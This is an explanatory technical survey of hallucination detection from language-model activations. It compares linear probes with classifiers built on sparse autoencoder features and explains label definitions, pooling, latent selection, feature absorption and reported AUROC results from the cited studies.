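# Detecting hallucinations and factual errors: sparse autoencoder features compared with linear probes

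## What is a hallucination detector that reads a model's activations?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text is equally fluent whether or not it is true. Output that is false, invented or unsupported is usually called a hallucination. A hallucination detector is a second program, normally much smaller, that scores how likely each answer is to be a hallucination. A person or another system can then check the answer or withhold it.

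Some hallucination detectors take as input a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way to each token. The model has to compute these anyway, so the detector adds almost no computation, though only someone with access to the model's internals can build one. Many detectors instead look claims up with a search engine, ask another model to judge the answer, or draw several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree. These methods get expensive. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches.

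Researchers build these detectors in two ways. One is to fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, directly to the activations of labelled examples. The other is to first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks them up into features from a large dictionary learned without labels, and then fit the classifier to those features.

### Four targets under one name

The word "hallucination" has no single agreed meaning. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a count of 31 distinct frameworks for it and use the broadest definition themselves, which includes any error. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mostly divide hallucinations into conflicts with facts about the world and conflicts with the prompt or supplied text. A finer division is more useful for detectors, because a detector can only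 learn what its training labels mark, and the labels in this literature mark four different things.

One kind of error is **a false statement put to the model**, where the model only processes a sentence that somebody else wrote. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed Meta's LLaMA-2 models sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They filled a template from a public list of world cities, once with the right country and once with a wrong one, so they knew each sentence's label from how they had built it. They also drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears among the true sentences. Otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a detector could have scored well using that word alone. They distinguish true statements from correct question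 answering, and by their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

**A wrong answer from memory** is closer to what most people mean by hallucination. The model gets a question without any supporting text and has to answer from what it learned in training. Orgad and colleagues ask questions such as what the capital of Connecticut is, let the model answer freely, and label each response by comparing it with the known answer, in this case Hartford. They mostly use simple automatic rules for the comparison, and they leave out refusals. The labels apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model may get the same question right.

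Long answers have no answer key, so Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, search the web for each name, date and citation in a text and mark the ones it could not support. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 sampled items. When the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Any detector built on such labels is therefore trained and tested on fairly noisy data.

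Many applications give the model documents and tell it to answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The error to catch there is **an answer unfaithful to a supplied document**. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected nearly 18,000 such responses from six models. In one, the source passage gave weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in each response, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. They agreed on 91.8% of responses as a whole but on only 78.8% of the marked spans. The label depends on whether the source supports the answer, even when the answer is true. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention this, Niu and colleagues count a hallucination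 even if the restaurant does take them. By the same logic, an answer that faithfully repeats a mistake in the document is not a hallucination. Detectors often need one label per response, so *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span.

The last target is **a question the model cannot answer**. The label applies to the question, before the model answers, and the cause may be missing information in the text or a limitation of the model. The standard source for missing information is SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, built it by paying crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 questions that a given paragraph does not answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, which the paragraph mentions but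 does not name. These questions are labeled unanswerable because the writers were instructed to make them so, and a hand check of 100 found that 93% were.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) classified entities as known or unknown by testing Google's Gemma 2 models on attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. A chat model may decline to answer a question about an unknown entity, as Gemma 2 did when they asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. An unanswerable question therefore signals only a risk of hallucination.

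A score for "hallucination detection" means little unless the reader knows which kind of hallucination it measures. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) argue that treating all kinds as one category contributes to the field's problems, and they suggest targeting narrower, clearly defined kinds instead.

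### Where the numbers come from

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in terms that most later work has adopted. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes it. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

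A model produces one such vector for every token at every layer. An answer of 100 tokens from a model with 32 layers gives 3,200 vectors, so people building a detector have to choose which to use. The choice of token matters because information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. A vector from the end of the question may show whether the model is equipped to answer, but it cannot reflect which answer the model then gives. Marks and Tegmark use the vector at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. Ferrando and colleagues use the last token of the entity's name, while Orgad and colleagues get their best results from the tokens that carry the answer ("Hartford"). Researchers commonly try several layers and keep the one that does best on examples set aside for this purpose.

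### The linear probe

Call the chosen vector x. A linear probe turns it into a probability p that the answer is wrong:

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as x. The product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the constant b shifts this total. The sigmoid function then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. For Llama-2-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the detector consists of 4,096 weights and b, or 4,097 numbers.

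Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression, which adjusts them until answers labelled wrong get a high p and answers labelled right get a low p. The vector w is like an arrow through the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it x lies. If true and false statements separate along this arrow, it is a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark favour a simpler way to find a truth direction, called difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

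Either way, the detector learns whatever correlates with the label in the training set, which may be falsehood or something like the word "China".

### The sparse autoencoder

A single entry of the residual stream seldom means anything by itself. The leading explanation is superposition: a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and each entry takes part in many of them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives this as the reason for using SAEs, which try to undo the overlap. An SAE is a small separate network with two steps:

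f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder first turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a latent, and its value is how strongly that latent fires on the token. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x, called x̂. Each latent has its own decoder direction, a fixed vector stored in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then adds the results and the constant b_dec. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping down the number of latents that fire. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that these two aims conflict. Allowing fewer latents to fire makes x̂ a less accurate approximation of x.

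The function σ decides which latents fire. Suppose that four latents have the values −1.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.5 before this step (their pre-activations).

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, so three latents fire.
- TopK keeps only the k largest values. With k = 1, the latent at 2.5 fires alone.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, which it learns in training. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. If all four thresholds were 0.5, the latents at 0.9 and 2.5 would fire.

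An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Much of this research relies on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its standard SAEs have an L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses sparser SAEs from the successor collection, Gemma Scope 2. Each has 16,384 latents, of which between 10 and 20, or about one in a thousand, fire on an average token.

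Researchers train an SAE without labelling any text as true or false, and the finished dictionary is not a detector. To build a detector from it, known as an SAE probe, they must choose latents, combine their values over the tokens of an answer, and fit a classifier to the same kind of labelled examples that a linear probe needs.

### How to score a detector

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often shortened to AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

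AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. Using a detector, however, requires setting a threshold, and the share of its flags that are correct then depends heavily on how common wrong answers are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 70% of the wrong answers (its recall) and falsely flags 10% of the right ones will flag 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 27% of its 130 flags are correct. The 70% and 10% rates are about what Obeso and colleagues report for their strongest detectors on long text, although they counted by name or date instead of by answer.

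If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector, with the same AUROC, would raise 400 flags and 350 of them would be correct. Both situations occur in practice. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the share of hallucinated responses ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. As models make fewer mistakes, a detector has to improve to keep the same share of its flags correct.

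### Raw activations or a learned dictionary

An SAE computes its latents from x, so they cannot contain any information about the answer that x lacks, but they may present it in a form that is easier to use. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that latents often correspond to recognisable concepts, which raw activations rarely do. A classifier that needs only a few such latents might be less likely to fit accidents of its training set than a probe with thousands of free weights, and a person could look up what those latents respond to. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs capture real abstractions. If they do, there should be latents for "this question has no answer" that work for both a paragraph with a missing fact and an equation with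 an undefined variable.

However, SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from a few active latents, which does not guarantee that any latent tracks falsehood. A classifier that uses only the latents also loses any information missing from the reconstruction, while a linear probe still has access to all of x. Experiments are needed to determine whether a dictionary learned without labels gives a better basis for detection than the raw activations.

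## How does a classifier on SAE latents differ from a linear probe?

Both detectors start from the same labelled answers and activations. An SAE probe needs two extra steps, encoding the activations into latents and selecting which latents to use, and these change how the other steps work.

| Step | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a layer | Any layer | A layer that has a trained SAE |
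| Represent each token | The vector x, with a few thousand entries | The latents f(x), from 16,384 to about a million, nearly all zero |
| Combine the tokens | Use one token, or pool the probe's scores | Use one token, or take each latent's highest value |
| Select inputs | Usually keep every entry of x | Keep k latents, often between 1 and 128 |
| Fit the classifier | Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, or difference of means | A threshold on one latent, logistic regression with an L1 penalty, or an additive model |

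### From tokens to one list of latents

A linear probe can use any layer, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses the one with the best AUROC, averaged over three random seeds. An SAE works for only one layer of one model, so an SAE probe has to use a layer that already has a trained SAE. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) study a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Earlier work had found the best accuracy at layer 21, but layer 20 had a matching SAE.

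The performance of a classifier on SAE latents also depends on the choice of SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried a range of Gemma Scope SAEs on 113 classification tasks. Dictionary size made little difference, but SAEs with a higher L0 (more latents firing per token) gave better probes. At Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, built detectors for prompts about bioweapons and got better results on most of their test sets when the SAE's training data included extra biology text.

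The encoder then turns each token into latents. An answer of 100 tokens gives 100 lists of latents, and the classifier needs one. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token, by which point the model has read the whole text. The main alternative is max pooling, which keeps each latent's highest value over the tokens:

z_i = max over t of f_i(x_t)

Suppose a latent's activation is 2.5 on an invented date and 0 on the other 99 tokens. Max pooling keeps the 2.5, while averaging shrinks it to 0.025. Using only the last token gives 0 unless the answer ends with the date.

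Xiong and colleagues give a theoretical argument for max pooling. Suppose a latent fires on each token independently, with probability p₁ in hallucinated answers and p₀ in faithful ones. If the latent is unlikely to fire anywhere in an answer, the information that its maximum activation gives about the label grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This condition can fail in long answers. With p₁ = 0.002 and p₀ = 0.001, the latent fires at least once in 18% of hallucinated answers of 100 tokens and in 10% of faithful ones. In answers of 5,000 tokens, it fires at least once in over 99% of both, so whether it fired barely helps to tell them apart.

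Max pooling makes less sense for the raw vector, whose single entries seldom mean anything by themselves, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly there. A linear probe can instead score every token and take the highest score. It can also learn which tokens to attend to, with a second weight vector q:

score = Σ_t α_t (v · x_t), where the weights α_t are the softmax of q · x_t

The softmax turns the values q · x_t into positive weights that sum to 1. A fair baseline for a max-pooled SAE probe is a linear probe that can use all the tokens in one of these ways.

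### Choosing the latents

The simplest selection rule compares averages. For each latent, take its mean value over the false examples, subtract its mean over the true ones, and ignore the sign:

s_i = | mean of z_i over false − mean of z_i over true |

The classifier uses the k latents with the largest s_i, which favours latents that take large values. Suppose latent A fires at 10 on 20% of false answers and 10% of true ones, while latent B fires at 0.5 on every false answer and never on a true one. The differences in mean activation are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher even though B separates the classes perfectly.

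Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures how much a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label y:

I(z_i; y) = Σ p(z_i, y) log₂ [ p(z_i, y) / (p(z_i) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over the possible values of the latent and the label. With equal numbers of true and false answers, latent B scores 1 bit, the maximum, and latent A scores 0.014 bits. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses only whether a latent fired, while Xiong and colleagues' detector, RAGLens, sorts the pooled values into bins.

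It is also possible to choose latents by their effect on the model's output. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, score each latent by how far it pushes the model towards a wrong token and away from the correct one:

C_i = f_i(x) × d_i · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and u_wrong and u_correct are the vectors the model's final step uses to score the wrong and correct tokens. The rule keeps the 100 latents with the largest average magnitude, out of 131,072. It needs a known wrong token and a known correct token for each training example. It also counts only the latent's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

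Finally, an L1 penalty can select latents while the classifier trains. It adds λ Σ |w_i| to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. The penalty grows in proportion to each weight's size, even near zero, so weights that barely help end up at exactly zero. The L2 penalty, λ Σ w_i², is tiny for small weights and leaves most of them in place. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared L1 selection with selection by mean differences for detecting harmful requests and found similar results.

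### Fitting the classifier

With one latent, the classifier is just a cut-off: flag the answer if the latent exceeds it. With several, most studies use logistic regression, as for a linear probe. Xiong and colleagues use an additive model, which replaces each weight with a learned curve g_i:

log-odds of hallucination = β₀ + Σ g_i(z_i)

An additive model sums a curve for each latent to get the log-odds, the total that goes into the sigmoid. A curve can jump when the latent starts to fire and then level off, which a single weight can't do. An additive model still can't express "exactly one of these two latents fires", but a decision tree can. When Bricken, Marcus and colleagues fitted trees to latents, the cut-offs were close to zero, so each branch in effect tests whether a latent fired.

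### Without thresholds, an SAE probe is a linear probe

Suppose we remove the step that sets most latents to zero and fit a linear classifier to all the pre-activations, with weights v and a constant c. Its score at one token is

v · (W_enc x + b_enc) + c = (W_encᵀ v) · x + (v · b_enc + c)

The second bracket is a constant. The first is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, so this is a linear probe with w = W_encᵀ v. These weights define a single direction in the original space, whether the dictionary has 16,000 latents or a million. Some SAEs subtract a bias from x before encoding, as in the formula in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), but this changes only the constant.

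A classifier that uses only k of the pre-activations is still a linear probe, but its weight vector w must be a combination of the corresponding k encoder rows. The threshold makes the SAE probe non-linear, because it discards every value below the cut-off, even if that value is informative. In a TopK SAE, the cut-off also varies between tokens, because the SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest pre-activations for each token.

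The relation works in the other direction too. The decoder rebuilds x as a sum of decoder directions, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls whatever is left over the SAE error term, e. Any linear probe's score therefore splits into contributions from the latents:

w · x = Σ f_i(x) (w · d_i) + w · b_dec + w · e

Tiwari and colleagues use the sum over latents to find which latents a truth probe depends on. In that sum, a linear probe is already a classifier on the latents, with weight w · d_i on latent i, plus a term w · e from the SAE's reconstruction error e. An SAE probe with free weights on all the latents could reproduce everything except w · e. A k-sparse SAE probe also drops most of the latents, in the hope that the ones it keeps are more reliable.

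### Two toy cases

The effect of the threshold is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose x = (x₁, x₂) and the SAE has two latents. The first measures x₁ and fires only when x₁ > 0.5, and the second does the same for x₂.

The linear probe x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 separates a false answer at (0.4, 0.4) from a true one at (0.1, 0.1), scoring them +0.3 and −0.3. Both SAE latents are zero for both answers, so no classifier on those latents can tell the answers apart. More latents wouldn't help if the evidence in each coordinate stayed equally weak. With a hundred coordinates at 0.4 for the false answer and at 0.1 for the true one, the sums are 40 and 10, but every latent is still zero.

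Suppose the training points are instead (1, 0.3) for the false answer and (0, −0.3) for the true one. Only x₁ is related to falsehood. x₂ is another feature, perhaps the topic, that happens to differ between the two examples. The difference of means is (1, 0.6), and putting the boundary halfway between the points gives the probe x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.5, which classifies both training points correctly. For a new true answer at (0, 1), where the topic is strongly present, the probe gives 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 and wrongly flags the answer as false. The latent on x₂ was inactive on both training points, so selecting latents by mean difference or mutual information would not have picked it. The latent on x₁ was active on the false answer and is inactive on the new one, so the SAE probe classifies the new answer correctly.

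Logistic regression would have made the same mistake as the difference of means, because with only two training points it finds the same direction. An L1 penalty on the raw coordinates could have avoided the mistake by putting all the weight on x₁, but only because the coordinates in this toy example line up with the concepts. The coordinates of a real residual stream mostly don't line up with concepts, and the SAE is supposed to supply axes that do.

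### Why a few latents might generalise better

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, and more data from the same source removes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout that source but fails elsewhere, as the topic does in the toy case. Smith and colleagues expected sparse SAE probes to do better on new kinds of data, because a few latents would capture the main concept, while a dense probe can use many weak cues.

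The argument about noise rests partly on parameter counts. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights and a constant, while an SAE probe with 16 latents has only 17 parameters. But this count understates how much fitting the SAE probe involves, because those 16 latents were chosen by searching the whole dictionary. Suppose there are ten training answers, and each of 131,072 latents has an even chance of firing on each answer. About 128 of the latents would match the labels perfectly by chance. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the selection within each training fold, so that the held-out examples don't affect which latents are chosen.

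In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue from superposition that a linear probe for one concept also picks up interference from others, even if every concept adds its own direction to x. They calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a non-linear method can recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,096. These figures leave out constant factors, so only the size of the gap is meaningful. Because of this interference, a linear probe may work on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail on new ones.

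In experiments on synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, a method that was given the correct dictionary and solved for the active concepts separately on each input stayed about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts. SAEs had no consistent advantage over a linear probe. The directions in their dictionaries were substantially wrong, and replacing their encoders with the per-input method didn't fix the problem. The results are a good argument for sparse decomposition, but the argument doesn't extend to existing SAEs.

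There is also little evidence that hallucination detectors need the non-linearity. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compares linear probes with small neural networks on 12 dataset-model pairs, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01. This doesn't rule out failures on new combinations, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect them.

### What the dictionary can lose

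The most direct disadvantage of using latents is reconstruction error. The SAE that Tiwari and colleagues use has a normalised squared error of 0.21, so roughly a fifth of the activation (by squared length) is missing from the latents. The missing part can carry information about the label. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on the error alone and were surprised that it did about as well as classifiers on the latents or on the raw activations. They suspect that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves part of each one in the error. Feeding the error classifier's output to the SAE probe as an extra input closed the gap to the linear probe where there was one, but the resulting detector no longer uses only latents.

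**Feature splitting** spreads one concept over several latents as the dictionary grows. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64. With 4,096 features it had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. If a concept like "unsupported detail" splits into dates, names and amounts, a one-latent detector catches only one of them. A larger k fixes this if the training data contain examples of each.

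**Feature absorption** is harder to fix, because the latent looks right but fails on particular cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe it as happening when a latent seems to track a concept but doesn't fire where a more specific latent has taken over part of its direction. They found a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that classifies words starting with S quite well but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with a linear probe for "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

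Sparsity causes absorption. The activation for "short" can be written as d_S + d_short. Two latents, one for each direction, can reconstruct it together. A single latent whose decoder direction is d_S + d_short reconstructs it just as well, and the training objective favors this solution because it uses one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss when one feature only ever occurs together with a broader one. They found it in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Absorption doesn't affect a linear probe, because d_S is still present in x whichever latent supplies it. In a detector built on SAE latents, a latent for invented details might not fire on a familiar type, such as made-up citations, because that type has its own latent.

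Some concepts may have no latent in a given SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, and some of them improved reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nobody can determine in advance which concepts an SAE will learn. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), even two training runs on the same data can yield different concepts. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE probe therefore depends on a particular SAE training run.

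Incidental cues can have latents too, and this weakens the case for sparsity more than any of the losses above. If the training points in the second toy case were (1, 0.9) and (0, 0), both latents would fire only on the false answer. They would have the same mutual information with the label, and picking the one on x₂ would bring back the false alarm. Smith and colleagues had this problem with an early version of their data, in which only the harmless prompts contained questions. A latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts.

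They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. If so, no small combination of latents would capture it, even with a perfect dictionary. The same could be true of falsehood. A linear probe could still find a usable direction by mixing many concepts, but some of them might be cues like x₂.

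## How well do linear probes flag false statements and wrong answers?

Linear probes reach AUROCs above 0.95 on several standard benchmarks, but the best-documented probes get roughly 0.85 to 0.95 on text that models write themselves. The gap matters because a deployed detector has to judge the model's own answers, while most experiments have a model read answers that someone else supplied.

### From SAPLMA to truth directions

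Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). It was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, and its input was one layer's activations at the last word of a statement. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in values from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing 1 with another element's number, 34. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

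At the best layer, SAPLMA averaged 71% accuracy with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy with Llama-2-7B ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier got only 54% when it used sentence representations from BERT, an older language model.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA, trained on supplied statements, on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself. They gave the model a true statement, let it write the next one, and had three people fact-check the 245 usable results. SAPLMA labelled only 56% to 64% of these correctly, depending on the layer, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. This was partly because of the threshold, which led SAPLMA to label about 70% of the sentences true when 48.6% were. Resetting the threshold on a held-out part of the data raised accuracy to between 65% and 71%. The drop from the supplied statements also reflects a change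 in the kind of sentence as well as in who wrote it, because the model's sentences were vaguer than the templates. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that these classifiers fail on negated statements. They rebuilt SAPLMA on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, got similar accuracy, and then tested it on supplied statements containing "not". Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts but 37% to 41% on negated facts, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some other feature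 that correlates with truth in the training sets.

An accuracy of 37% is odd, because a classifier with no information would get 50%. Something was pointing the wrong way. Marks and Tegmark suggest a candidate, which they call close association: "Paris" and "France" belong together whether or not the sentence says that Paris is *not* in France. A little algebra shows what this would do. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the two terms belong together and −1 if they don't. Suppose the activation is

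x = t·u + a·v + other features

where u is a truth direction and v is an association direction at right angles to it. In plain statements a equals t, so the difference of means points along u + v. In negated statements a equals −t, and the difference of means points along u − v. A probe built from plain statements therefore gives a negated statement the score

(u + v) · (t·u − t·v) = t(|u|² − |v|²)

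If association is the stronger signal, the score has the wrong sign and the probe does worse than guessing. If the two signals are equally strong, the two difference-of-means directions are at right angles. If truth is stronger, the two directions are roughly the same.

Marks and Tegmark found that, in the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and aligned in later layers. Model size also made a difference, as the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" claims about numbers were opposite in Llama-2-13B but the same in Llama-2-70B.

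Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements should avoid this problem, because the v terms cancel and the difference of means points along u. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons and their opposites correctly labelled more than 95% of supplied Spanish–English translations.

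They also checked whether these probes merely detect likely text. For negated translations, a statement's truth correlates at −0.89 with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it, so a probe for likely text should fail there. Probes they trained on likely and unlikely non-factual text did score below chance on such sets.

A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's labeling moved from FALSE toward TRUE, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). In Llama-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction only 0.13, although the two probes were about equally accurate. But the result is hard to interpret, because a difference-of-means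 direction from likely and unlikely text, rather than true and false statements, scored 0.70.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is Universal*, 2024) addressed the negation problem with a classifier that uses two directions and accounts for whether a statement is negated. It labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. Negation therefore looks like a fixable gap in the training data, but probes may also rely on other cues that nobody has tested.

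### High scores on supplied answers

Later work moved from single statements to answers and summaries, and scores rose. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tests linear probes on three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that they run on an ordinary graphics card. For each benchmark, the model processed 400 prompts that included an answer, and half of the answers were truthful. The probes had AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval-QA, where a passage accompanies each question, and 0.921 to 0.960 on FEVER, a set of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. Their lowest AUROCs, 0.904 to 0.915, were on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate common human mistakes. A small neural network raised the top TruthfulQA score to 0.925, its largest gain on any benchmark.

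These figures are for the best of about 30 layers, apparently chosen on the same 80 or so test examples used for scoring, so they are slightly optimistic. At the usual threshold, the linear probes labelled 80% to 83% of the TruthfulQA answers correctly, which is less impressive than an AUROC of 0.91 may sound.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) built a detector for text that a source document doesn't support. The detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. Instead, a separate "observer" model processes the document and a continuation, and a linear probe classifies the continuation using the observer's activations at the final full stop. OpenAI models wrote all the continuations and were instructed either to stick to the source or to introduce a plausible but unsupported detail.

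With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe's F1 was 0.99 on one set of news articles and 0.97 on another. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). On ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the plot (for example, a bald character goes for a haircut), the F1 was only 0.75. That is not much better than the 0.67 that comes from flagging every item in a set that is half hallucinated. With a 27-billion-parameter observer, the F1 on ContraTales was 0.84.

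In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) give the most detailed account of what such probes detect. They used three models of about the same size and three benchmarks, again with supplied answers, and averaged the results over the nine combinations. A logistic regression probe with a strong L2 penalty reached an AUROC of 0.952. Projecting the activations onto the difference-of-means direction, which they call the mean shift, reduced each answer to a single number and gave an AUROC of 0.834.

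Why does the full probe do better, if the classes differ mainly by a shift of their averages? Suppose that y is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a factual one, and that some unrelated disturbance n affects two coordinates equally:

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n

The class averages differ only in x₁, so a difference-of-means probe uses x₁ alone, and n adds noise to its scores. The linear probe x₁ − x₂ cancels n and recovers y exactly. Lee and colleagues found that this kind of effect explained most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. A classifier that uses only the class averages and an estimate of how the coordinates vary together reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

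They also removed the mean-shift direction from the activations, and the AUROC fell to 0.499. This drop is largely to be expected, because removing that direction makes the two class averages equal. Any linear score w · x then has the same average for both classes, so a linear probe can barely separate them. In the toy case, removing x₁ leaves only n. The experiment doesn't show whether non-linear information remains. The results on intact activations are better evidence for linearity, since a neural network came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations.

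Lee and colleagues designed twelve more elaborate alternatives, such as tracking how activations change from layer to layer. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, and the twelfth only works across datasets. Many are simplified versions built for this test, and some use ideas from detectors designed to work while a model is generating. The linear probe's margin over these alternatives therefore probably overstates its lead over the best rival methods.

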